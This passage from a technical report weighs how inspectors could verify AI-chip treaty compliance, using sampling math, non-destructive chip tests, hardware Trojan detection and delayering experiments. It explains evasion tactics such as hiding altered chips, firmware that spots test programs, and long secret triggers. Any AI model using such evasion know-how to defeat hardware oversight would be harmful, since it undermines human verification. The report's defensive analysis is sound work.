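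Here, s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of R days, N is the number of chips the owner has, and T is the length of the training run in days. The run uses d = H/(aT) chips, where H is the number of arithmetic operations in the run and a is the number one chip can perform in a day. If a chip used for the run logs f fingerprints per day at random times, the chance that it has logged at least one in the monitoring period is the sensitivity, p = 1 − e^(−fR).

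| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year if the owner has 1,000 chips | If the owner has 100,000 | If the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
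| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

*Shavit's results for language models that existed in 2023 and for larger ones he projected.*

These figures are for a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumed H100s that perform 10^15 operations per second and one fingerprint every ten days on average, which makes p about 95 percent. He also assumed that the violator divides the work perfectly among the chips and uses their full speed, so that it needs as few chips as possible. Fingerprints from the permitted first part of a run are not evidence of a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors must also be able to rely on the log or detect tampering.

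Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a violator attempting a training run of about 10^25 operations. The violator could finish the run in a year with about 105 of these chips. Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. If each inspection destroyed the chip, the losses would be about $7 billion a year at $30,000 per chip.

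Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but the stock has since grown past that number. The newsletter *Weekly* (2026) quotes a New York Times article of 29 July 2026 that puts the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million, based on Epoch AI's research.

In Shavit's formula, the number of inspections depends on the combined computing power of all chips, so it doesn't simply double. Inspectors would need about 155,000 checks a year to catch the same run if the average chip today were only as fast as an H100, and about 460,000 if it were three times as fast. Epoch AI estimated the world's total computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), compared with 30 million in Shavit's scenario. This suggests that the lower number of checks was closer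 at the time.

The world's total computing power is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. To keep catching a training run of a fixed size, inspectors would have to check more chips in proportion to the total. A lower limit on training runs would also increase the work. The draft agreement prohibits runs that 32 H100s could complete in a year, about a tenth the size of the run in Shavit's worldwide estimate. Given the world's computing power in January 2026, catching a run that small would take about 1.1 million inspections a year, or 1,100 inspectors.

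Baker considered a much larger violation and stock. He assumed that a violator needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and that the world has 2.5 billion chips that could be used this way. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. His formula, F × ln b / ln(1 − d/N), is the same shortcut, where F is the number of inspection rounds a year. It assumes that the test never misses.

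For comparison, Baker notes that the IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, and guesses that its inspectors examine another 140,000 items during inventories. He describes his calculations as extremely rough and his assumed stock of 2.5 billion chips as very conservative. That stock is 125 times the 20 million chips counted in 2026. With 20 million chips and his other assumptions unchanged, inspectors would need to examine only about 460 to 4,600 chips a year.

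Shavit's figure of 232,000 falls within Baker's range largely by coincidence. Shavit assumes a violator who uses about 1 chip in 95,000, while Baker assumes one who uses between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250,000. Applied to today's stock of chips, the two sets of assumptions give results that differ by a factor of at least 30. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the smallest violation they want to catch before they could work out how many inspectors to hire.

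### Why a factory's sampling plan is the wrong model

Manufacturers have used sampling for decades to decide whether to accept a delivery. The best-known international standard for this is ISO 2859. A buyer tests a sample and accepts the lot if it contains no more than a set number of defective items, called the acceptance number. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* explains that such a plan balances the producer's risk, which is that a lot of acceptable quality fails, against the consumer's risk, which is that a lot of unacceptable quality passes.

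A buyer who tolerates 1 percent faulty chips might test 295 chips from the lot in the example and accept the lot if no more than seven are faulty. The lot would then pass about 99 percent of the time, but under a treaty it should fail. The IAEA's manual uses an acceptance number of zero, so a single defect in the sample counts as detection.

A tolerated defect rate works in a factory because defects are accidents and the manufacturer would prefer fewer. If a treaty set such a rate, the inspected party would know how many chips it could safely alter. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), which covers checking imports for pests, lists the tolerance level, the level of detection and the efficacy of detection as separate parameters. A chip treaty could do the same and set the tolerance at zero.

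Zero tolerance would also penalize honest factories, because they make mistakes too. If a factory's testers accidentally left a fuse intact in 10 chips out of 10,000, so that these ran faster than allowed, a sample of 295 would include at least one of them 26 percent of the time. Treating every such chip as proof of cheating would regularly lead to accusations against honest manufacturers.

After finding a defect, IAEA inspectors can calculate a follow-up sample, and chip inspectors could do the same. Once the laboratory had made sure that the flagged chip wasn't a false alarm, a larger second sample would show whether the problem affects ten chips or a thousand. Production records might show whether the affected chips all came from one careless shift.

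### Repeating the inspection

Inspectors can spread the tests over several rounds. If they draw 25 chips at random every month, each round has a 22 percent chance of catching the violation in the example. The chance of missing it in all twelve rounds is about 5 percent, so the detection probability over the year is 95 percent. This takes 300 chips in total, almost the same as the 295 needed for a single inspection.

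Spreading the tests out keeps fewer chips out of use at any time and gives the owner a reason to stay compliant all year. But it takes longer to catch a violation (four to five months on average), and the calculation assumes that the violation lasts. An owner who loads forbidden firmware for one month and then removes it faces only one round of tests, with a 22 percent chance of detection, unless the firmware leaves traces. If the owner knows the date of each round, the chance may be close to zero, which is one more reason to inspect at random times.

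Every round should draw from the complete list of chips, including those that have already passed, except for any destroyed in testing. If chips were removed after passing, the owner would know which ones no inspector would look at again and could alter them.

A violator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculated that under his scheme this raises the chance of avoiding detection by less than 5 percent, because each chip would then be subject to more rounds of inspection.

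### Choosing where to hide the chips

The inspected party decides which chips to alter, and can study the inspectors' methods first. Suppose the 10,000 chips are split between a large data centre with 6,000, a smaller one with 3,000 and a storage site with 1,000. The inspectors can test only 297. They could take 99 from each site, or about 3 percent from each, which is 178, 89 and 30 chips. The table shows the inspected party's chance of escaping detection if the test is perfect.

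| Where the 100 altered chips are | Inspectors take 99 from each site | Inspectors take the same share from each site |
|---|---|---|
| All in the large data centre | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| All in the smaller data centre | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| All at the storage site | Under 0.01% | 4.0% |
| Spread in proportion to the size of each site | 4.7% | 4.8% |

The inspectors and the inspected party are players in a game with opposite interests. If the inspectors take the same number of chips from each data centre, the inspected party does best to put all the altered chips in the large one, where each chip is least likely to be drawn. If they take the same share from each, every altered chip runs about the same risk wherever it is, and no hiding place raises the chance of escape above 5 percent. Dividing a lot into groups and sampling each one is called stratified sampling. The IAEA's manual shows that its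 formula protects against every way of dividing a theft among the groups. The manual also uses game theory to calculate the sample sizes, assuming that the thief chooses the best possible strategy. For the fuel plant, this gives nearly the same result, with 479 items instead of 470 in the first group.

Sampling equal shares is right only if all chips are equally useful to a violator. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. A violator would need only about 44 TPUv7s to match the computing power of 100 H100s, so inspectors would need to sample about 670 chips from a lot of 10,000 TPUv7s. Lots of faster chips need larger samples, as do lots of containers with more uranium.

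Inspectors should also draw individual chips rather than whole servers, even if that means opening nearly 300 servers. Suppose each server holds eight chips and the inspectors, for convenience, pick 37 servers at random and test all 296 chips inside. The inspected party could then concentrate its 100 altered chips in 13 servers, which would raise its chance of escaping detection from 5 percent to about 68 percent.

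Shavit points out that several firms could each contribute a few chips to one forbidden training run, perhaps because their government tells them to. Inspecting any one firm would then be unlikely to find a chip used for the run. He suggests that an international inspectorate sample from all owners' chips as if they were a single stock. This requires more inspections, so he expects it to be practical only for the largest runs.

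### Choosing how many chips to alter

The sample size formula needs a value for d, the number of altered chips, but the inspected party chooses that number. Inspectors usually set d to the smallest number of altered chips that would matter. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models the nuclear equivalent, an operator who steals the required amount of material by emptying as few items as possible. If a violator needs at least 100 altered chips for them to be useful, a rational one will alter exactly 100, since each additional chip increases the risk of detection.

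Sometimes there is no such minimum, because every altered chip brings a small benefit. Suppose each altered chip is worth one unit to the inspected party if the violation stays hidden, and nothing if the inspectors find it. With a sample of 295 chips and a perfect test, the inspected party does best by altering about 33 chips, for an expected gain of about 12 units. Inspectors who planned for 100 altered chips would miss this violation 37 percent of the time.

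If detection carries a penalty worth 10 altered chips to the inspected party, its best choice drops to about 23 altered chips. If the penalty is worth 33 or more, it expects no gain from altering even one. In general, deterring any alteration requires a penalty worth at least N/n − 1 altered chips. If the test detects only half of the altered chips in the sample, the inspectors need a penalty about twice as large or a sample twice the size.

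Suppose again that fewer than 100 altered chips would be useless to a cheater, and that inspectors can't visit every lot. If the inspected party would lose as much from detection as it would gain from success, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 50 percent. Inspectors whose samples catch the violation 95 percent of the time could reach that level by visiting 53 percent of lots, chosen at random. If the party would lose only a tenth as much as it would gain, inspectors would have to visit 96 percent. These figures depend on how much a government would fear exposure, which laboratory tests can't measure. Deterrence also depends on inspectors continuing their visits even after years of finding nothing.

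## Tests on a working chip

Inspectors can learn a good deal about a chip by timing its work, feeding it unusual inputs, and measuring the power it draws and the radio waves it gives off. These tests leave the chip intact, so inspectors can run them on hundreds of chips instead of a handful. The tests are good at catching a chip that breaks the rules during the test, but much worse at catching one that could break them later.

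### Measuring a performance ceiling

Inspectors can measure a chip's arithmetic rate by timing it as it multiplies two large tables of numbers. Multiplying two square tables with 16,384 rows each takes about 8.8 trillion operations, which an H100 would finish in 8.9 milliseconds at its stated rate of 989 trillion operations per second. Inspectors can measure memory bandwidth by timing the chip as it reads a block of data too large for the small, fast memory on the die. If it reads 80 gigabytes in 25 milliseconds, the bandwidth is 3.2 terabytes per second. They can measure the speed of a link by timing the transfer of a large block of data from one chip to another.

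Unlike a company publishing benchmarks, a party subject to a performance ceiling wants its chip to look slow. Inspectors should therefore write the test programs themselves, choose the power and cooling settings, and use their own clock. If they relied on a timer inside the chip, firmware could run that timer at twice the correct rate, and the chip would appear to work at half its real speed. Inspectors should also test every number format, because many AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. They should test every port too, because a slow cable can make a fast port seem slow.

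Even a careful measurement gives only a lower bound on how fast a chip can run. Suppose the limit is 500 trillion operations per second. If the chip reaches 600 trillion, it exceeds the limit. If it reaches 350 trillion, it may comply, or it may be capable of more than the test showed because the test program suits it badly or the firmware is slowing it down.

Inspectors can narrow down a new chip's peak speed by comparing it with a known chip, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If an H100 reaches 70 percent of its known peak on a test program, and the new chip is equally efficient, then a measured 350 trillion operations per second implies a peak of about 500 trillion. But if the program uses only 35 percent of the new chip's capacity, the true peak is 1,000 trillion. The comparison works best when the two chips have similar designs, but the inspecting party is least likely to have a similar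 chip when its rival developed the new one alone.

To set an upper bound on a chip's performance, inspectors need images of the circuit, from which they can count the arithmetic units. A chip with 250,000 units, each performing two operations per clock tick, would reach 750 trillion operations per second at 1.5 gigahertz. Baker and colleagues propose measuring the clock speed electromagnetically. A chip's clock emits a faint radio signal at its own frequency, so inspectors can measure it with an antenna instead of relying on the speed the chip reports. The antenna measures only the current speed. If the owner later raised the clock to 2 gigahertz, the same chip would reach 1,000 trillion operations per second.

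### Missing circuits, blown fuses and firmware

Suppose inspectors correctly measure a chip's current top speed as 400 trillion operations per second. The chip may have only enough arithmetic units for that speed, it may have twice as many with half of them cut off by blown fuses, or all its units may be connected while firmware keeps the clock slow. A speed test gives the same result in all three cases, but the owner's options for raising the speed are very different.

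If the circuitry is absent, the owner needs another chip to get past the limit. If fuses have cut it off, someone would have to repair each chip physically, which is slow and may ruin it. Other fuses only store a setting that the firmware reads when the chip starts, and firmware that ignores the setting removes the limit. If the limit is only in the firmware, a single file can lift it on every chip in a data centre, probably within hours.

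O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some mechanisms for AI chips may need only new firmware or drivers (the software through which a computer controls its chips), building on security features the chips already have. This approach may appeal to negotiators because it is quick and could work on existing chips. One such mechanism is offline licensing, under which a chip performs certain operations only if it has a licence. A speed test on an unlicensed chip would confirm that those operations are blocked, but would not measure what the chip can do once they are unlocked.

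### A limit that came and went

The cryptocurrency mining limiter on Nvidia's graphics cards, which Wasil and colleagues cite in their discussion of AI chips, shows how little a measured speed can reveal about the silicon. Nvidia introduced the limiter because miners were buying cards that gamers were struggling to get. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining rate by around 50 percent. An Nvidia spokesman said at the time that the limiter was more than a driver setting and, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware.

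The mining limit failed within weeks, without anyone having to break the handshake. In March 2021, Nvidia released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiting code, so cards could mine at their full rate. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card checks whether a driver carries a valid signature. This one did, because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date.

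The result also depended on how the owner had set up the card. Notebookcheck reported that with the new driver, the limit disappeared only if the card was the computer's main one and had a display connected. On other cards it set in after a few minutes, so someone who tested one for only a minute would have measured the full rate.

Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia restored the limit with another driver. In May 2021 Nvidia launched more cards with a limiter, but developers of mining software soon found ways around it. A later Nvidia driver removed the limit. Guru3D describes a user whose RTX 3080 Ti mined at double its usual rate after the update, with no change to the chip.

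The limit applied to only one kind of work, which is more worrying for treaty inspectors. A general speed test on an RTX 3060 would have shown nothing unusual, because only mining set off the limiter. An inspected party could use the same method in reverse, writing firmware that recognises the inspectors' test program and slows the chip until the test ends. Inspectors could make this harder by timing real AI training programs that the owner hasn't seen and varying how long they run.

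Nvidia at least had announced that it wanted the limit to hold. A designer working with the owner would not.

### Guessing the trigger

The most direct way to look for a hidden function is to give the chip work and check the answers. Baker and colleagues propose a version of this for monitoring data centres. Inspectors would record some of the programs that AI chips run, then rerun a random sample on chips that both sides have secured, to check that the instructions do what the inspected party declares. This could expose a function that is always active, but one with a trigger would remain inactive until the trigger occurred.

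Suppose the trigger is a secret code of k bits that has to appear at one of the chip's inputs. There are 2^k possible codes, so a random input has a chance of 1 in 2^k of being the right one. After T random tests, the chance of having activated the function is approximately

T/2^k

as long as the result is small. (For larger values, the chance is 1 − e^(−T/2^k).) A billion tests per second for a year makes about 3.2 × 10^16 tests. Against a 64-bit code, this gives a chance of 0.17 percent.

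If every chip in a lot has the hidden function, inspectors can divide the search among many chips. This makes a 64-bit search much easier but doesn't help meaningfully with a 128-bit one.

| Length of the code | One chip tested for a year | 10,000 chips tested for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 35% | Practically certain |
| 64 bits | 0.17% | Practically certain |
| 72 bits | 0.0007% | 6.5% |
| 128 bits | About 1 in 10^22 | About 1 in 10^18 |

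*Chance of hitting a secret code at a billion random tests per second per chip.*

Each extra bit doubles the inspectors' work but requires only a few more transistors. To be safe from guessing, a designer will therefore choose 128 bits or more. In an AI chip, the designer could easily hide such a code among the billions of numbers that make up a model. The figures also understate the inspectors' difficulty, because they assume that someone would notice the activation. If the hidden function only wrote a false entry in a log, the chip's answers would still be correct.

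A trigger can also be a timer. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes about 2.3 years to run out, far longer than a laboratory is likely to keep a chip. The counter needs no input, so testers cannot set it off sooner by changing the inputs.

Inspectors do much better if the trigger is a rare event inside the declared circuit. Suppose a Trojan waits until eight particular wires are all on at once, and under random inputs each is on once in 1,000 tests, independently of the others. The trigger then occurs once in 10^24 tests, so random testing at a billion tests per second would take about 30 million years to produce it. Because the wires belong to the declared design, software can use the netlist to work backwards from each wire that is rarely on to the inputs that switch it on, and then look for inputs that switch on many of these wires together. Engineers call this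 directed test generation. If the chosen inputs had each of the eight wires on half the time, still independently, the trigger would occur about once in 256 tests.

It doesn't help against a secret code. The declared netlist leaves out the circuit that compares the input with the code, so nothing in the netlist distinguishes the code from any other 128-bit number.

Well-chosen inputs can help inspectors find a hardware Trojan even if they never trigger it. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) cites work by Banga and colleagues, who generated inputs that help distinguish the electrical signals of a clean circuit from those of a circuit with a Trojan. With such inputs, inspectors don't have to rely on the chip giving a wrong answer.

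### Comparing chips with a reference

A dormant circuit can still leave physical traces. Its transistors leak a little current, and the part that detects the trigger may switch on and off constantly. The circuit also adds load to the wires it taps, which slightly delays their signals. Laboratories can measure a chip's power, timing or electromagnetic emissions during a fixed task and compare them with a reference chip's. Engineers call these side channels because they reveal what a chip is doing without passing through its normal outputs.

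The difficulty is that no two honest chips are quite alike. Tiny differences in manufacturing make one chip draw more power or run slightly faster than its neighbour from the same wafer. Say that the power draw of compliant chips follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and that a laboratory flags chips that draw unusually much. If it accepts false alarms on 1 percent of compliant chips, it has to set the threshold 2.33 percent above the average. The test sensitivity then depends on how much power the hidden circuit adds:

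- If the circuit adds 4 percent, the laboratory catches the chip 95 percent of the time.
- If it adds 1 percent, the figure is 9 percent.
- If it adds 0.1 percent, the figure is 1.3 percent, hardly more than the false alarm rate.

Repeating the measurement doesn't solve this, because it only averages out the noise in the instruments. A genuine chip that draws 2 percent too much power will do so every time. To detect smaller circuits, laboratories need a signal that varies less among genuine chips, for instance by measuring one small region of the chip or a narrow band of frequencies.

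Side-channel analysis can typically find a Trojan only if it is no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). In a chip with 100 billion transistors, the smallest Trojan it could find would have 10 to 100 million transistors. A circuit that recognises a 128-bit code needs only a few thousand. Methods have improved since 2015, but finding a circuit that small would require a more than thousandfold improvement on the 2015 limit.

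A Trojan's designer can also deliberately build it to evade tests. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* describes two Trojans in 40 chips made by TSMC. The Trojans leaked a secret key by slightly altering the chips' radio transmissions. Production tests could not detect them because the alterations stayed within the margins that the specification allows for manufacturing variation. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan used power gating, which cuts power to idle circuitry, to hide a dormant Trojan from side-channel comparison.

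If production was altered, a reference chip from it would contain the Trojan too. Inspectors could therefore measure a few chips, then take them apart to confirm that they are clean, and keep the measurements as the reference. But those chips would be new, while chips from a data centre may have run hot for years. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) lists ageing among the ordinary effects that complicate electrical comparisons.

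*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method meant to work without a reference. It looks for statistical clusters in a chip's electromagnetic emissions that would suggest two modes of operation. In tests on encryption circuits, it clearly separated normal operation from the activity of four Trojans. But the method looks for Trojans that have been activated, so it doesn't help an inspector who can't guess the 128-bit code.

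### What experiments have detected

Most of these experiments use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. Researchers can load and measure a clean circuit, then do the same with one containing a Trojan, which is much cheaper than having a foundry make both.

Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*, tested 100 separate FPGA boards, so their results include real variation between chips. They randomly loaded each board with either a clean circuit or one with a Trojan added. They then directed a radio wave at each chip and measured the reflection at multiples of the clock frequency. As transistors switch, they change how strongly the chip reflects the wave, and a Trojan alters this pattern even while it is dormant. The team used software to sort the boards into groups with similar patterns,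 without a reference chip.

The software sorted all boards correctly for nine dormant Trojans in three circuits, including when the researchers shrank the trigger to 0.19 percent of the original circuit. Even if errors are independent, a perfect score on 100 boards is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. In a chip with 100 billion transistors, 0.19 percent is 190 million transistors, so the result is little evidence that the software would detect a small trigger in an AI chip.

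Grouping the chips doesn't show which ones are clean, so Nguyen and colleagues would take apart one chip from each group and apply the finding to the rest of that group. If this worked on AI chips, it would make inspections far cheaper. In the lot of 10,000 chips with 100 altered ones, inspectors would still have to measure about 295 chips, but if these fell into two groups, they would need to destroy only two chips, worth $60,000, instead of all 295, worth $8.9 million. If every chip had the same Trojan, they would all fall into one group, and taking one apart could still expose the change.

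Results are less clear-cut when testers measure only the power supply. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) used public power recordings of an FPGA running an encryption circuit, with and without each of eight Trojans that leak the secret key. There were about 10,000 recordings of each condition. They converted each recording into its frequencies and trained a neural network to tell the clean circuit from the one with a Trojan. On recordings it hadn't seen in training, the network was right 89.56 percent of the time while the Trojans were dormant and 92.31 percent while they were active. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

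Accuracy on dormant Trojans varied widely around the average. The network recognised one Trojan every time, and Senevirathne and Rezaei attribute such results to a counter that runs even before the Trojan is triggered. Accuracy was only 77.3 percent for a Trojan that leaks the key through tiny changes in leakage current.

An inspector should expect lower accuracy, because the researchers trained a separate network for each Trojan using examples of that same Trojan, and nobody would have such examples of a rival state's secret circuit. All recordings for a given Trojan also came from a single FPGA, so they did not capture the differences between untampered chips. When the researchers imitated such differences by distorting the recordings, accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to 84.10 percent at 15 percent distortion and to 80.42 percent at 20 percent.

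False alarms are not reported separately. If the network made errors equally often on clean and altered circuits, it would wrongly flag about 10 percent of compliant chips. In a sample of 295 compliant chips, someone would have to take a closer look at about 30 of them.

Thummala and colleagues suggest measuring chips' power use after quick functional checks to decide which ones to take apart. Functional checks miss changes that leave a chip's normal outputs intact, and taking a chip apart requires days to weeks. Their detector learns only from normal chips and flags whatever looks different, so it needs no examples of Trojans. They developed it for microcontrollers, simple chips like those that run household appliances.

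In a package with several dies, one die can be used to test another. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses a circuit on one die to sense changes in the electrical impedance of the die next to it. With 500 measurements of each version, the sensor could distinguish an encryption circuit with a Trojan from a clean one. The experiment used programmable dies, so adding the sensor was easy. In an AI chip, the manufacturer would have to build it in, and inspectors would have to check the sensor too.

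### Recognising a single chip

The manufacturing variation that hides small Trojans also gives every chip a kind of fingerprint. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that even a website can detect this fingerprint in a graphics processor (GPU), the category that includes most AI chips. The website had the visitor's GPU draw points in parallel, gave a slow task to one execution unit at a time, and used the small differences in speed to identify the device.

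In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) fingerprinted 24 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips, rented from a cloud provider. The processing units inside a chip race to increase a shared counter, and each records the value it finds. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip. A random number called a seed sets small delays before each attempt. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't answer a new seed by replaying an old fingerprint.

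They ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They used eight runs as the register and matched the other two to the most similar entry in it. A single run, which takes about 2.9 seconds, identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 percent).

The fingerprint could help inspectors confirm that the chip in the laboratory is the one they drew. A secret key serves the same purpose, but Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract it. The fingerprint isn't ready to replace the key. The test involved finding the right chip among 24, which is much easier than finding it among 10,000. The test also always picked the closest entry, whereas inspectors would also have to recognise a substitute that isn't in the register. Tee and Happel still want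 to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether an owner could simulate a chip quickly enough to fake its fingerprint.

Even a perfect fingerprint would show only that the chip is the one inspectors registered, not that it complies with the treaty. If the manufacturer had built a hidden function into the chip before registration, the fingerprint would still match at every later inspection.

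## Taking chips apart and comparing them with the design

A hidden function takes up space on the silicon even if no test on a working chip triggers it. A laboratory can take the chip apart to look for the function, but this destroys the chip and takes a great deal of microscope time.

### From the package to a map of the circuit

The laboratory first opens the package, usually with heat, acid or a milling machine, and separates the dies. It then examines them with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. These microscopes can show details of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but *X-ray world record*, a press release from the Swiss technical university EPFL, explains that the electrons don't travel far enough into the material to show what lies beneath the surface. The laboratory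 therefore has to image one layer, remove it and image the next.

Removing a layer evenly is difficult. Technicians polish or etch away a film much thinner than a hair across a die that can be almost three centimetres wide. If the polishing is slightly tilted, it cuts into the next layer at one edge before it has removed all of the current layer at the opposite edge. A laboratory that only wants to see the transistors, which are at the bottom, can avoid most of this difficulty by grinding away the silicon from the back of the die.

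Each picture covers a tiny part of the die, so software stitches thousands of overlapping pictures into one map per layer. It then aligns each map with the inspectors' reference. An alignment error of one cell's width would make every cell look wrong.

### Matching the silicon, the layout and the netlist

The silicon may match the declared layout even though the layout doesn't match the declared netlist, so inspectors have to check both.

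Comparing the silicon with the layout means comparing shapes. To compare a layout with a netlist, software has to recognise which transistors form which circuit element, follow the wires through the layers, and produce its own netlist, a process called circuit extraction. Baker and colleagues point out that the chip industry has established methods for both tasks, because firms take chips apart to find out why they failed or to support lawsuits over intellectual property.

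Inspectors need a microscope only to compare the silicon with the layout file. Once the two match, software can extract the circuit from the file, which is free of the dust and blur that affect microscope images. Designers routinely check their own layouts this way before production. If the inspected party withholds the layout, inspectors have to extract the circuit from the microscope images, and every misread connection puts an error into their netlist.

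A netlist of logic elements may also leave out analogue additions, which work with gradually changing voltages rather than ones and zeros. One example is a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a certain wire switches and sets off a hidden function when it is full. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that delayering selected parts of a chip may reveal even these additions.

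Baker and colleagues also propose imaging to check some of the firmware. When a chip starts, its firmware reports on itself, so malicious firmware could give a false report. A laboratory could instead delayer the memory that stores the firmware and read the contents under a microscope. Ideally, they would limit this check to the first program the chip runs.

### What to compare the images with

Inspectors who have the declared layout file can check any chip against it, including the first of its kind. This comparison finds only departures from the file, so inspectors have to trust the designer. They also have to obtain the file, which designers guard closely.

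Inspectors who don't have the design file can image a reference chip and a sampled chip in the same way and look for differences. In one respect this is easier than comparing a chip with its layout, because manufacturing rounds corners and blurs shapes that are sharp in the layout, and both chips will show these effects. The reference chip has to be trustworthy and of the same revision as the sample. Imaging destroys it, so afterwards the inspectors have only its pictures.

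If they have neither, they can compare the sampled chips with one another, which can reveal only selective changes.

Inspectors could also compare parts of an AI chip with each other, because a single die contains many copies of the same processing unit, more than a hundred in an H100. A circuit added to only one copy would stand out from the others, even without a layout or a reference chip. A careful designer would avoid this by adding the circuit to every copy or putting it elsewhere on the die.

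### An experiment on four generations of chips

Comparing chips with their design files is well known in the industry, but Walendy, e7p and Becker note a lack of comprehensive public case studies in *Unlocking Hardware Security*. Becker's group in Bochum, Germany, therefore carried one out with other researchers, published as *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). They looked for small changes in chips from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors.

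The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so they altered the design files instead. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate and had both the files and the chips. He edited the files, and colleagues compared them with the unaltered chips without knowing what he had changed or where. The comparison works the same way whether the chip or the design file has been altered.

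The edits concerned standard cells, ready-made blocks of transistors that each perform a simple logical operation. Design software arranges them in rows and plugs the gaps with filler cells, which do nothing. Each file contained ten changes at random positions:

- Four imitated an added cell. The file showed a filler cell where the chip had a working one.
- Six imitated a replaced cell. The file named a different type of cell from the one in the chip.

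In total, the researchers had to find 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells.

The team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and took several thousand images of the lowest layer. Images taken from the back are mirrored, and stitching them together had distorted the resulting map into a slight trapezoid. To align the map with the design file, the team had to correct its perspective as well as shift, rotate and scale it. Software then cut out the image of each cell.

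To find added cells, the software looked for vias, tiny vertical metal connections, where the file showed only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a template of the type named in the file, paying particular attention to the pattern of vias. The team's conference slides give these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
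| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours at the microscope | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
| Hours of computing | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 |

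The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip. The samples are too small to give precise detection rates. The team found all 30 changes in the three older generations, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10 percent. It found three of the six replaced cells at 28 nanometres, which is consistent with a detection rate anywhere between 12 and 88 percent.

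A hidden function usually needs more than one cell, though, and inspectors only have to recognise one of them as out of place. A circuit that recognises a 128-bit code would probably need hundreds of cells, so making the code long enough to resist guessing also gives inspectors more to find. The researchers found all 16 added cells, even at 28 nanometres.

False alarms may be the bigger problem. The 28-nanometre chip had 360 false alarms and seven correct detections, so only about one flag in 52 was correct. Across all four chips, dust and debris caused false alarms on 161 cells. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The team expects better results from machine learning, a clean room and microscopes built for imaging chips. It has published its images, design data and software for others to try.

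The experiment assumed an honest designer and a dishonest foundry or shipper. It also covered only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a change that affected only the wiring above it.

Treaty inspectors could test their laboratories the same way, by secretly editing the layout file. Anyone with the file can make these edits, whereas planting altered chips among the samples would require the manufacturer's help. If a laboratory were given 59 secret edits and found them all, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such changes.

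### What changes with an AI chip

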